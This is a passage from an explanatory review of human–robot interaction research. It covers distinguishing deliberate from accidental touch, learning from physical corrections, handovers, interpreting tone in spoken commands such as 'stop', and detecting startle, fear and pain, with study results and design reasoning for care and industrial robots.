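*A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation* (Mohammadi Amin, Rezayati and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method of detecting a collision, which is to report one whenever a signal such as the external torque exceeds a fixed threshold. This is the simplest method and is enough for a protective stop, but it doesn't show whether the person meant to touch the robot.

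### Telling a collision from a deliberate push

The difference matters because the right responses conflict. A robot should follow the hand of someone guiding its arm, but back off if it has just hit someone.

Lippi and colleagues trained one neural network to detect human contact and another to decide whether the contact was deliberate or accidental. The second network received only the strength of the force over time, not its direction. After an accidental contact, the robot moved away until the person was at a safe distance. If someone deliberately pushed its gripper, the robot let them guide it, but if they pushed higher up the arm, it changed its posture and carried on with its task.

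The second network correctly classified about 90 per cent of readings from the person who had supplied the training data, and about 82 per cent from four new people. The robot took readings 50 times a second, and some errors occurred at the start of a contact, before the network had enough data. In a demonstration, it took up to a second to recognise a deliberate push, which would be a long delay if the arm were pressing on somebody's hand.

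The training data covered about five minutes of contact, half of it accidental. People must have staged at least some of the accidents, since real ones don't happen on request. A staged bump may well differ from a real one, in which the person is startled and may grab the arm to keep their balance.

*Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, recognising whether a touch was a tap, a push or a grab. One of the best models missed 3.0 per cent of contacts and gave false alarms in 3.7 per cent of the data without contact. Another missed only 0.1 per cent of contacts but gave false alarms in 6.2 per cent of the data without contact. Some of these false alarms followed real touches, because the tests also counted an error when a model took more than 150 milliseconds to detect that a touch had ended.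 When the first model detected a contact, it identified the kind of touch correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

These scores are higher than Lippi and colleagues', but the task was easier. Taps, pushes and grabs differ in form, whereas an accidental touch can have exactly the same form as an instruction. If someone stumbles and catches hold of the robot's arm, a classifier that labels the touch a grab is correct. But if the designers have made "grab" mean "follow my hand", the robot will follow that person's hand as they fall.

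Additional sensors can help distinguish intended touches from accidental ones. Mohammadi Amin and colleagues combined touch sensing with cameras that classify what the person is doing, for example walking past, watching the robot or working with it. If the robot's arm touches the elbow of someone walking past, the contact is probably accidental. They admit that even a human can find it hard to tell from pictures alone whether someone is working with the robot or watching it from dangerously close by. *FMG- and RNN-Based Estimation of Motor Intention of Upper-Limb Motion* instead used a band that senses the muscles of the forearm. The robot slowed down and released its brakes when contact was intended, and planned a movement out of the way when it wasn't. However, a band on one arm doesn't help when the robot bumps into the other arm.

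Some robots classify whatever they touch as soft or hard and treat soft things as human. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) warns that many parts of the body are fairly hard, so a robot may mistake a person for an object and fail to protect them. A robot that is uncertain about a contact should therefore respond in a way that is safe if the contact was an accident, such as stopping and relieving the pressure. If the person was trying to guide the arm, they can push again after a brief delay.

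### Pushes compared with buttons

A touch can be an explicit instruction once people have agreed what it means. In *Tap and Push*, Gleeson, Currie and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether such instructions are better than buttons.

In the first study, twenty people placed four bolts on a board, and a small desktop robot touched each bolt as if tightening it. A sideways tap sent the robot to the next position, a downward tap made it tighten the bolt, and an upward tap sent it home. People finished the ordinary version of the task 1.8 seconds sooner with buttons than with taps, and they tended to like the robot better when using buttons. The robot was rather floppy and often misread taps, and 45 per cent of participants commented on difficulties with touch. Some tapped too gently because they were afraid of breaking it.

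The second experiment used a stiffer, human-sized arm and 23 people. Moving the arm between six bolts in a random order took about 3.4 seconds less with pushes than with buttons. Guiding it into a cup by hand took almost 22 seconds less than using buttons that moved it 3 millimetres at a time. For the cup task, 57 per cent strongly preferred touch and nobody strongly preferred buttons. Both the robot and the tasks had changed since the first experiment, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the results. But the cup task suits pushing because the hand supplies direction, distance and speed at once.

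Kassem, Saad and colleagues found opinion more evenly divided in *Push Me* (2024). Their 23 participants, all in their twenties, watched a robot sort coloured cubes and corrected its deliberate mistakes, either by nudging its arm or by pressing buttons on a phone. Both methods scored well for usability, with 87.7 out of 100 for the phone and 81.6 for nudging. Nine people preferred nudging, nine preferred the phone and five had no preference. Nudging was more enjoyable but took more physical effort.

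Participants in these experiments had little reason to touch the robot except to instruct it, so we can learn little from the results about accidental commands. Gleeson and colleagues did guard against one kind of accident by limiting the robot's force in a collision with a motionless hand to 0.8 newtons and ignoring taps below 1.5 newtons, so that a robot that bumped into a resting hand would not register the bump as a command. In Kassem and colleagues' system, the start of a push could look like a tap. A tap sensibly meant "pause", so the touch that was easiest to make by mistake had the least dangerous effect.

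### A push as a correction

So far, a push has affected only what the robot does at that moment. Many robots give way when someone pushes them and then return to their original plan. If that plan is wrong, the person has to keep pushing.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat a push as information about its objective. It scores each possible path by adding up features, such as height above a table, and multiplying each by a weight that represents how much the person cares about it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path that the push suggests and compares it with the path it had planned. Using the same kind of reasoning as Jeon and colleagues' formula for choices, it then adjusts each weight:

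new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

The number α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the care robot gives the height of the stretch a weight of 0.3, meaning that higher is better, and α is 0.02 per centimetre. The person pushes the arm down so that the path peaks 10 centimetres lower. The weight falls by 0.2, to 0.1. A second push of the same size lowers it to −0.1, and the robot will prefer lower stretches from then on.

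Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup in unwanted ways, such as too high above a table or too close to a laptop. People spent less time and effort pushing this arm than pushing one that only gave way.

But people can rarely push in a way that changes only one thing. If someone lowers the robot's arm and also moves it 3 centimetres outwards, the formula will treat the outward movement as a preference for keeping the arm further from their body. In a follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), the same researchers had the robot identify the single feature the person was most likely trying to change and adjust only that one. People taught the robot more successfully this way, especially when several features needed changing.

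*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) deals with pushes that none of the robot's features can explain. For example, someone may be steering the arm around a sleeping cat when the robot has no feature for cats. The robot estimates how relevant each push is to the features it has, and learns little from a push that seems irrelevant.

This filters out some accidents, but not all. If the person in the stretching exercise loses their balance and leans on the arm, they push it straight down, just as they would to ask for a lower stretch. Two such stumbles would reverse the weight in the example above. The robot should give way to the pressure in either case, so it doesn't need to know the reason before it responds. It should be slower to change its plan for tomorrow, and it can first ask, "Should I stop at this height from now on?"

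### Handing something over

When a robot hands someone a mug, it has to decide when to let go. People rarely say "let go now"; they take hold of the mug and pull. Most would not call the pull a signal, since they are just taking the mug, but a robot's grip can be stronger than theirs, so the pull works only if the robot responds to it.

The pull works as a command because the robot has just held out the mug, which is like asking "Do you want this?" A person who grips the mug and takes its weight is clearly answering yes. The same pull would mean something else if the robot were putting the mug away in a cupboard, and it might mean nothing if someone's sleeve had caught the handle.

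Letting go is also risky, because the robot cannot undo it. If it opened its gripper at any tug above a certain force, a knock could spill hot tea over the person's lap. People have a better method, in which the giver keeps the object safe and the receiver sets the pace. In *Grip Forces and Load Forces in Handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) measured the forces as eighteen people, working in pairs, passed objects to each other. Givers loosened their grip roughly in step with the weight the receiver had taken.

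A robot can copy this with a simple rule:

grip = light minimum grip + k × weight still on the robot

where k depends on how slippery the object is. A 300-gram mug weighs about 3 newtons. When the person has taken half of that, the robot has relaxed the part of its grip that depends on weight by half, and it still has hold of the mug. If the person's fingers slip, the weight returns and the grip tightens again. The robot opens its gripper completely only when the person is carrying all the weight. Up to that last moment, a misread pull does no harm, just as a misread glance did no harm on Jacob's map of ships.

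### When a look or a touch is enough

A look can supplement an instruction by showing which object the person means, as when someone says "that driver" while looking at one. Before the person speaks, a look can justify a small, easily reversed preparation, such as moving an empty gripper closer to the menu. The robot should not treat a look as an instruction to grasp, lift or hand over anything unless the person has chosen to control it by gaze and has a reliable way to confirm or cancel. People shouldn't have to avoid looking at the muffins to keep the robot from serving one.

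Touch can do more than a look. A deliberate push can replace an instruction about where the robot's arm should go, because giving way is usually safe even if the robot has misread the push. A tap can replace a button press if people have agreed on its meaning, though a touch that starts a dangerous movement should be hard to make by accident. A pull on an object the robot has offered can replace the words "let go".

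| Touch during the stretching exercise | What the robot should do without waiting for words | What it should not infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hand resting lightly on its arm | Carry on as instructed | That the person wants to guide it |
| Steady pressure against the lift | Stop raising the arm and yield, while still supporting it | That every future stretch should be lower |
| A sudden knock | Stop and relieve the pressure | That the person has given an instruction |
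| A pull to get free of its hold | Stop and loosen its hold as the person takes the arm's weight | That it may simply drop the arm |

In the opening example, the force sensors can show whether the hand on the robot's forearm is resisting the lift, but not why the person gripped it. If the hand is resisting, the robot should stop rising and ask. If the hand is only squeezing, the robot has less reason to yield, and the wince matters more in deciding whether to ask.

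## Tone of voice

Every spoken instruction carries a second signal in the speaker's tone of voice, even when the speaker makes no gesture and looks at nothing relevant. Tone can show whether the words are meant as an order, a question, a joke or something else. It can also show how urgent the matter is, or reveal a feeling, including one the speaker would rather hide.

Speakers normally choose their tone deliberately when it forms part of the instruction, but tone that reveals a feeling is often involuntary, like a wince. An urgent tone can be either, since people raise their voices on purpose and also because they are frightened.

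### Three ways to say "stop"

A shouted "Stop!" is an urgent order, and the person shouting is probably alarmed. The shout may be a reason for the robot to brake harder if it can do so safely, but a calm "stop" is just as binding.

A rising pitch can turn "Stop" from a command into a question, such as "Are you about to stop?" or "Did you just ask me whether to stop?" The person then wants an answer, and not necessarily a halt. However, some people's voices also rise when they give an order politely or nervously. The robot can allow for both meanings by holding still while it answers.

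A laughed "stop" is the most ambiguous. The person may be joking with a visitor, or may be laughing because the robot's grip tickles, which people do even when they hate it. The robot should stop. Even if it treated the word only as evidence and not as a command, the illustrative figures used earlier for a full stop would justify halting if one laughed "stop" in 200 were serious. People who want to play a game that involves shouting "stop" can agree on a different stop word beforehand.

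Researchers have hardly tested how voice systems respond to laughter when a caller's feelings require protective action. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on simulated phone calls, and only one of the calls that required such action included laughter.

### Kismet

Early social robots used tone partly because they understood few words. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a recogniser that used tone and ignored words. Its design drew on the psychologist Anne Fernald's finding that mothers use distinct pitch patterns to praise, forbid, comfort and alert their babies. The recogniser ran on Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose babyish face and movable ears, eyebrows and lips encouraged adults to speak to it in the same exaggerated way.

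The software measured pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) and sorted each utterance in stages. It first separated quiet speech, which was either comforting or neutral, from louder speech. Among the louder utterances, prohibitions had a low average pitch and highly variable energy. Approval and calls for attention were both high-pitched, so the software told them apart mainly by the sharp rise and fall in pitch typical of approval.

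| Message | Typical sound | Recognised from two familiar speakers | Recognised from five new speakers, when strongly expressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Pitch rises and falls sharply | 64 of 84 | 14 of 18 |
| Attention | Pitch rises | 55 of 77 | 8 of 20 |
| Prohibition | Low, loud and clipped | 78 of 80 | 20 of 23 |
| Comfort | Quiet, with falling pitch | 55 of 68 | 16 of 26 |

The recogniser correctly classified about 82 per cent of utterances, including neutral ones, from two women whose recordings had also trained it. The new speakers were also women, and spoke to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. The recogniser misclassified calls for attention partly because people used the robot's name, and they tended to say "Kismet" with the rise and fall in pitch typical of praise.

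The software scored 98 per cent on prohibitions, but its accuracy depends on who is speaking and how forcefully. When the new speakers' prohibitions were of medium or weak strength, it recognised only 18 of 56 and classified most of the others as neutral. That is a problem for a stop command, which has to work the first time. It matters less when someone is teaching a robot, because they can scold it again until it frowns, as several people did. Kismet's designers also damped sudden changes of mood, so that one prohibition after a run of praise would not be enough to upset it.

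### What speech models do with tone

Newer speech models process words and sound together, so they can use tone to interpret a sentence. Emphasis, for example, can change what a command implies. "Don't lift the *left* arm" suggests that the robot should lift the right one, while "Don't *lift* the left arm" suggests that it should do something else with the left. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tests whether models can choose between two meanings of a recorded sentence based on which words the speaker stressed. People chose correctly 92.6 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5 per cent, while many of the other models did little better than guessing. Models can learn this skill, since one that Yosha and colleagues trained for the task reached 86.2 per cent.

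*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) tested whether a simulated robot could respond to intonation. The robot lifted one of two identical bottles and then heard either "Yes!", meaning it had the right one, or "Yes?", meaning it should switch. It succeeded in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 70 per cent for the best robot that received only a transcript.

Sarcasm is harder to recognise. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on written remarks with and without the recordings. Adding the recordings made it mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm more often, by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Chinese. People also sometimes miss sarcasm when they have only the audio. In *ProSarc* (2026), two listeners judged some remarks sincere, but a third person who had more than the audio recognised them as sarcastic.

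With emotional tone, the main difficulty is getting models to act on what they hear. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the systems played an emergency dispatcher and a crying caller insisted that everything was fine, each system ended the call in all five of its runs. When they played bank staff and a caller authorised a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, they approved it in 19 of 20 runs. Yet when asked directly, three of the four could reliably tell that these callers sounded distressed or frightened. When told not to rely on the words alone, the systems referred 15 of the 20 frightened callers' transfers to other staff, but they kept only one of the 20 calls with the crying caller open.

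Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found a similar gap in four openly available models. They searched the models' internal activity for information about tone, such as whether a speaker was asking or stating something. In seven of the 11 combinations of model and speech collection they tested, this information was present but influenced the answers less than a written description of the tone did.

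Writing down what the tone conveys before acting might therefore help. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) simulated customers who responded to an unsuitable suggestion with a hesitant "That could work..." Two small audio models found the best option 14.3 per cent of the time from transcripts and 15.1 per cent when they also received the sound. When they first had to record whether the customer's need was still unresolved, success rose to 39.6 per cent. But Mangla got almost no improvement from having a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, describe the caller's voice before acting. Its descriptions were often too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for a sobbing caller. A forced choice between "resolved" and "unresolved" leaves less room for understatement, which may explain the different results.

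Mangla's benchmark, the broadest of these tests, has 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes what the system should do. When the sound called for protective action, the 28 systems carried out the routine request anyway 41 per cent of the time. They took needless protective action on 12 per cent of ordinary calls. When the four leading systems recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words alone only 6 per cent of the time. For quieter states such as confusion or resignation, they did so 52 per cent of the time.

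The leading systems acted on a caller's emotional delivery mainly when their instructions included a rule for it. When given both a rule and a written description of the voice, Gemini 3.7 Flash handled 83 per cent of the emotional calls that originally had no rule, up from 40 per cent. These systems were phone agents, but the finding probably applies to robots too. If the care robot should pause and ask when someone says "keep going" in a resigned voice, its designers should put that rule in its instructions rather than rely on the model to infer it.

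### Hearing a spoken "stop"

For "stop", recognising the word matters more than interpreting the tone. Several robots have done well at this in small tests. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of a model on a humanoid so that one could listen while the other controlled the body. The robot obeyed a spoken emergency stop in all 30 trials. *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023) reports that a robot recognised "stop robot" in ten out of ten attempts over noise like that of a busy restaurant, but "open tool" in only seven. All the commands came from one speaker.

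The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts on an ordinary command only if the command ends with "execute", but it sensibly halts as soon as someone says "stop". It detected "stop" in every trial with three speakers. The arm stays halted until the user says "okay", which is riskier because a frightened person may well say "okay, okay" without wanting the arm to move.

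Perfect scores in small tests are weak evidence. After 30 successes in 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 10 successes in 10 trials, it could be about 26 per cent. People in a laboratory also know what they are about to say and usually say it clearly.

Other tests found more misses:

- The simulated robot that distinguished "Yes!" from "Yes?" also had to return to its starting position when someone said "reset" in mid-movement. It failed in 12 per cent of trials.
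- *Marvin* (2021) describes a home robot that needs a trigger word before each command. With other people talking, it detected the trigger 95 per cent of the time and then understood 84 per cent of commands, so about one attempt in five failed.
- A robot in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) recognised 94 per cent of Korean commands. It rejected any command, including "stop", unless its confidence was above 0.9, a threshold that could discard an unclear shout.

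Speech is harder to recognise when the speaker is alarmed or far from the microphone. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) compared recordings of the same phrases spoken with different emotions and from different places. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 58 per cent for neutral speech and 72 per cent for fearful speech. It was 55 per cent with the microphone near the speaker's body and 73 per cent from across the room. All the models performed poorly on shouted speech. These results suggest that a recogniser will do worse in an emergency than in a demonstration, but they are not miss rates for "stop", because spotting one expected word is easier than transcribing a sentence.

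A robot's own hardware can also make voices harder to pick up, as can the layout of the home. *An intent-based approach for creating assistive robots' control systems* (2020) describes a home robot whose built-in microphone was close to a motor in its head, and cupboards and pillars blocked voices from parts of the home. *WeHelp* (2024) reports that success depended heavily on the speaker's accent in tests of a helper robot for wheelchair users. Success may be even lower for people with atypical speech.

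Even when a robot recognises a word, it may respond too late. Many robots plan a short burst of movement and finish it before they respond to anything new. On the real arm in *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*, this left a gap of about 2.3 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 58 centimetres in that time. A voice stop needs a separate route to the motors so that it can interrupt the burst.

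These are further reasons to use a voice stop only as a backup to a physical one. The person who most needs the robot to stop may be frightened, far from the microphone and shouting over the motors, and a button works equally well under these conditions. But a button has to be within reach, so a voice stop is most valuable to someone whose hand is trapped or who sees the danger from across the room.

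### Why tone should not reverse the words

Speakers differ too much for a robot to treat tone as a command in its own right. Roche (2015) notes that cultural experience may strongly shape how people express and perceive feelings in speech. Language also matters. In Mandarin, for example, pitch distinguishes words. An old person's voice may tremble without fear, and some people sound cross when making an ordinary request. Breazeal and Aryananda noticed informally that men tended to be more reserved with the robot Kismet than women and children.

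Circumstances also change the voice. In *A study on the Lombard Effect in telepresence robotics* (2023), people spoke slightly louder when they could hear noise, a difference small enough for a listener to mistake for emotion. A robot could try to allow for such effects, but it would first have to judge the speaker correctly. GPT Realtime 2, one of the systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested, estimated the speakers' age at about five when adult voices read lines written for a small child.

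In sarcasm, tone reverses the meaning of the words. If a robot is overfilling someone's cup and they say, "Oh, lovely, keep pouring," they want it to stop. The tone and the spilled tea are reason enough for the robot to pause and ask, even if it can't tell whether "keep pouring" means "stop". If the remark was sincere, the person loses a few seconds.

The opposite mistake, in which a robot treats a "stop" as playful and carries on, is worse because a guess has led the robot to disobey a command. Tone may therefore make a robot slower to start or readier to pause, but it should never cancel "stop" or trigger a movement that nobody asked for.

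### A shout without clear words

The hardest case for this rule is an alarmed shout whose words the robot cannot make out. Suppose the care robot is raising the person's arm when somebody shouts from the kitchen, and the microphone picks up only a loud, blurred vowel. The tone has no words to supplement, and the last clear instruction was "keep going". A human helper would freeze, but a robot that followed the rule too literally would keep lifting the arm.

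The robot should freeze too, if it can hold the arm safely. The shout may well have contained a command that the robot failed to hear, and people who shout in alarm near a moving machine rarely want it to continue. Stopping is therefore a reasonable response, and the robot can then ask, "Did you want me to stop?" If nobody answers, it should stay where it is.

To do this, the robot needs a detector for alarmed voices that doesn't depend on recognising words. Seoul's metro installed scream detectors in women's toilets in 2018, according to *Emotions Beyond Words* (2023). Detection is harder in a living room, where football on the television or people calling the dog could set off a false alarm. If false alarms are frequent, slowing down may be a better first response than a full stop.

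The robot should not wait to identify the voice before halting. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020) reports that software trained on normal speech is worse at recognising speakers when they shout. A robot that halted only for its registered user might therefore ignore that user's shout in an emergency.

A shout detector also does not help someone who is too frightened to raise their voice. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a hotel guest asks in a frightened whisper for someone to collect the bags. Of the 23 systems that recognised the whisper, 20 simply sent a porter.

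## Flinching, fear and pain

Someone who is too frightened to shout may still flinch, pull away or grimace, and a robot can detect all of these with a camera or a force sensor. Their cause is harder to work out. A person whose eyebrows shoot up and shoulders jerk may be in pain, afraid of being hurt, or only surprised that the robot picked up the wrong spoon.

*Startle* is a reflex triggered by something sudden, and usually passes within about a second. *Fear* is an emotion about harm that may be coming, and can last as long as the threat does. *Pain* means something hurts now. *Surprise* is a response to an unexpected event, even a slow and harmless one.

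| State | Example | What may show | What the robot should do first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startle | The arm swings past someone's head | A blink, a jerk of the hands or shoulders | Slow down or hold still, without jerking back |
| Fear | The arm keeps coming towards someone's face | Leaning away, stiffness, a faster pulse | Stop approaching, then back away slowly |
| Pain | The robot bends a stiff joint too far | A grimace, muscles tightening against the movement | Stop adding force, keep the limb supported and ask |
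| Surprise at a mistake | The robot picks up the wrong pipe | Raised eyebrows, a laugh, an "oh" | Pause and ask |

A single event can cause flinching, pain and fear. A sudden tug on a sore shoulder, for example, may startle someone, hurt them and leave them afraid of the next stretch. Facial expressions can also have causes unrelated to a robot. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, point out that they can accompany sneezing, yawning or adjusting to bright light. They advise researchers to look for correlations between people's reactions and a robot's failures rather than assume that an expression has a meaning of its own.

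### Preventing a flinch

A flinch can cause an injury. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second and a startled person's hand jerks towards it at 2 metres per second. Even if the arm could stop instantly, the collision speed would fall by only a ninth. It is safer to avoid startling the person than to rely on the arm stopping.

*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes a speed limiter for this purpose. In an experiment with 29 people, the researchers measured how often involuntary movements occurred at different robot speeds and distances. The robot can then use the results to choose its top speed:

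speed limit at distance d = the highest v for which P(involuntary movement | v, d) ≤ p

where v is the robot's speed and p is the frequency of involuntary movements that its designers accept. The limiter works in real time, alongside the usual limits that prevent injury in a collision. It needs to know how far away the person is, but it does not have to interpret their face.

In a test with eleven people, the limiter prevented involuntary movement in five of six cases. It failed at the closest distance, where a flinch is most likely to end in a collision. Eleven people are also too few to show that flinches are rare.

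Designers also have to choose p. With a limit of 1 per cent, a robot that passes the same worker 200 times a shift would be allowed to cause two involuntary movements per shift. In practice there would probably be fewer, because people get used to a robot.

Training may speed this up. In an exploratory experiment, a robot approached each of 21 people head-on six times before a hands-on training session and six times after it. The experimenters counted signs of startle and surprise in both rounds and called the results promising. Shilon, Shevtsov and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Unexpected Cobot Movements on Human Stress Levels*, cite the experiment as showing that training can significantly reduce involuntary movements. However, some of the improvement may have come from having already seen the robot approach. Training regular users also does not prepare visitors.

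People also differ in how they react. In *Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes* (Hattori, Yamada and colleagues, 2014), a robot suddenly moved a sharp tool towards participants' eyes. Reaction time depended on the tool's starting distance, but not on the work participants were doing. Most participants differed from one another in their combination of reaction time and top speed. A single speed limit will therefore be needlessly slow for some people and too fast for others.

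### When people react to a robot's mistake

Most robot mistakes hurt nobody, and a robot that notices people's reactions to them can correct itself sooner. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that does this in two stages.

In the first stage, software measures small movements of the facial muscles and flags a possible error if they look like a reaction to one for more than half of a four-second period. A language model also flags remarks that hint at a problem without clearly reporting it. The robot ignores both triggers unless it is moving or has moved within the last three seconds. In the second stage, the robot pauses and asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" People can also report an error directly at any time.

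Half of the 28 participants worked with this robot, and the other half worked with one that relied entirely on spoken reports. Participants first built a bench from pipes. During this task, the robot failed to grasp one pipe and picked up a wrong one. Participants then told the robot how to pack food and office supplies. It put a jar of nuts in the office box, and it stopped for seven seconds between the boxes while holding some earbuds.

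| | Assembly | Packing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to detect an error, spoken reports only | 11.22 seconds | 6.74 seconds |
| Average time to detect an error, reactions and reports | 8.98 seconds | 4.78 seconds |
| Errors detected, spoken reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Errors detected, reactions and reports | 100% | 100% |
| Share of errors that the second robot caught through reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |

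In assembly, 60 per cent of the errors caught through people's reactions were detected from their faces and the rest from their remarks. In packing, 85.7 per cent were detected from faces. The software had learned from people's faces during a different assembly task, so its success in packing suggests that facial reactions are fairly similar across tasks.

Face reading explains only part of the improvement. People who worked with the robot that asked questions also reported errors sooner than the other group, on average after 9.77 seconds rather than 11.22 in assembly, and after 4.04 rather than 6.74 in packing. Stiber and colleagues think the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up. The averages may also be lower because the robot often asked before the slower reporters had said anything, so mainly quick reports were counted.

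The question mattered because faces are unreliable evidence. Someone building a bench may frown at the instructions or at a joint that won't fit. If the robot had undone its last action at every frown, it would have undone correct work. Because it asked, people could dismiss a false alarm with one word. The robot then carried on and temporarily required stronger evidence from the face. It also never asked directly whether it had made an error, so a needless question sounded more like a teammate checking in than a malfunction. Participants tended to like these questions. One said they hadn't planned to report a mistake until the robot asked how things were going, because they weren't sure it could fix it.

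Stiber and colleagues don't report how many false alarms there were. Each session lasted only about 50 minutes, and someone who heard the same sort of question every day for a month might like it less. Some participants also wanted the robot to involve them more when the stakes were high, by asking for help or explaining how it planned to correct the error.

Even at its faster average of 4.78 seconds, the system would be too slow to prevent an injury. The way it learns from answers would also be risky in a care robot. If someone habitually says "I'm fine" when a stretch hurts, the robot would become less sensitive to that person's facial expressions each time.

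### Pulse and sweat

Fear can quicken the pulse and make the skin sweat, which raises the skin's electrical conductance. A wristband can measure pulse and conductance even when the person's face is hidden. But excitement and effort have similar effects, so the readings show arousal in general rather than fear specifically.

Sudden arousal is hard to detect even in a laboratory. Shilon and colleagues had a robot arm write sentences on paper and occasionally stop partway or make an unexpected movement, sometimes towards the person watching. They measured the skin conductance of two participants, who had also programmed the experiment and so knew roughly what to expect. They then tested nine models on a session divided into 39 ordinary segments and two with surprising movements. Six models detected neither surprise. The best detected both but raised two false alarms. Some of the peaks in conductance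 occurred well before the robot did anything surprising.

The experiment had too little data to show that the method will never work. Other researchers have reported much better results. Shilon and colleagues cite a review of studies that detected stress from skin conductance with an average accuracy of 82.6 per cent. But individual results ranged from 42 to 100 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular device will perform.

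Longer-lasting stress may be easier to measure. In *Does it Feel Safer?*, Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues (2024) asked 20 men aged 21 to 26 to assemble wooden toys near a robot arm. The study used a workload questionnaire to measure stress, and the men scored higher when they shared a workspace with the arm than when it worked at another table. Whether the arm put parts on the table or directly into their hands made no significant difference.

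The way the robot avoided collisions also seemed to matter. A controller that treated the person as stationary caused less stress than the arm's standard controller, which stopped only after a collision. A more advanced controller, which predicted the person's movements, did not significantly reduce stress. Renz and colleagues suggest that its evasive movements were hard to understand because the arm was avoiding places where the person might move next.

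Renz and colleagues also trained models to predict stress from wristband readings and body movements over periods of 10 to 150 seconds. They labelled each period with the person's score on a questionnaire filled in at the end of the task. A model trained on such labels can learn whether a task was stressful overall, but not which movement frightened someone. A robot could reasonably use the model to keep a greater distance for the rest of the session, but it would be a poor basis for an immediate stop.

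People may also not understand why the robot has changed its behaviour. *Control Without Control* (2026), which discusses assistive robots that respond to heart rate, skin temperature and wincing, takes a sense of control to mean the perception that one's own behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. Someone who doesn't know their pulse has risen may think a robot is slowing down at random. The robot should say why it has slowed and let them tell it to speed up again.

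### When therapy is supposed to hurt

A robot that stopped at the first sign of pain would be useless for some kinds of physiotherapy. After a fracture near the knee, tissue inside the joint can stick together. Therapists bend the knee far enough to stretch this tissue, which hurts, but not so far that they cause another injury. *Pain State Classification of Stiff Knee Joint Using Electromyogram* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes work with patients at a hospital in Xi'an, where the target was a pain level of three on a numerical scale.

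Zheng and colleagues tried to detect this level from the electrical activity of four thigh muscles. They expected the muscles to tighten involuntarily as the bend began to hurt, and confirmed this in 12 patients while a therapist bent their knees. Seven other patients then wore a robotic exoskeleton that repeatedly bent the knee to the angle at which they had reported level three. A support vector machine and a random forest, two standard classifiers, distinguished muscle activity at that level from activity at lower levels with average accuracies of 87.9 and 89.1 per cent.

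The timing of mistakes matters more than the overall accuracy. The patient gets too little stretching in a bend if the software reports level three too early, but the robot may injure the joint if the report comes too late. Zheng and colleagues therefore preferred early reports. Over 56 bends, the support vector machine was late three times and the random forest four times. When they were early, the average error in the angle was 4.5 degrees for the random forest and 6.5 for the support vector machine.

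The exoskeleton did not act on these reports in the experiment, since it stopped at a preset angle. The classifiers also learned from other bends by the same patient, so a new patient would first have to supply some painful examples. The researchers counted all muscle activity recorded during bending as painless and all activity recorded while the robot held the knee still as painful, so a classifier might have learned to distinguish bending from holding. This is less likely because four healthy people who went through the same movements showed no consistent change in muscle activity.

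An accuracy near 90 per cent would mean many false alarms in everyday care. The support vector machine's average scores imply that about two fifths of the samples were painful, and that it misclassified roughly one painless sample in six as painful. If only 1 sample in 100 were painful and the error rates stayed the same, about 5 per cent of the alarms would be correct. This share might be higher for someone sitting comfortably, because the "painless" samples included mild pain and many of the mistakes came just before the knee reached its target angle. Even so, this detector is better suited to a short exercise in which everyone expects pain than to monitoring a person all day.

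*Multimodal Signal Analysis for Pain Recognition in Physiotherapy Using Wavelet Scattering Transform* describes earlier research in which software distinguished pain from no pain in the faces of patients with shoulder problems, with 92 per cent accuracy during movement tests. These tests resemble the stretching exercise, although the patients were not talking to a robot that was lifting their arm.

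Pain may be harder to detect during massage. The same paper deals with fascial therapy, in which a physiotherapist works directly on a patient's tissue. People exercising by themselves often move differently to protect a sore area, but the paper argues that patients don't do this in manual therapy because they can't control the source of the pain. A massage robot that relied on protective movements might therefore miss pain it was causing.

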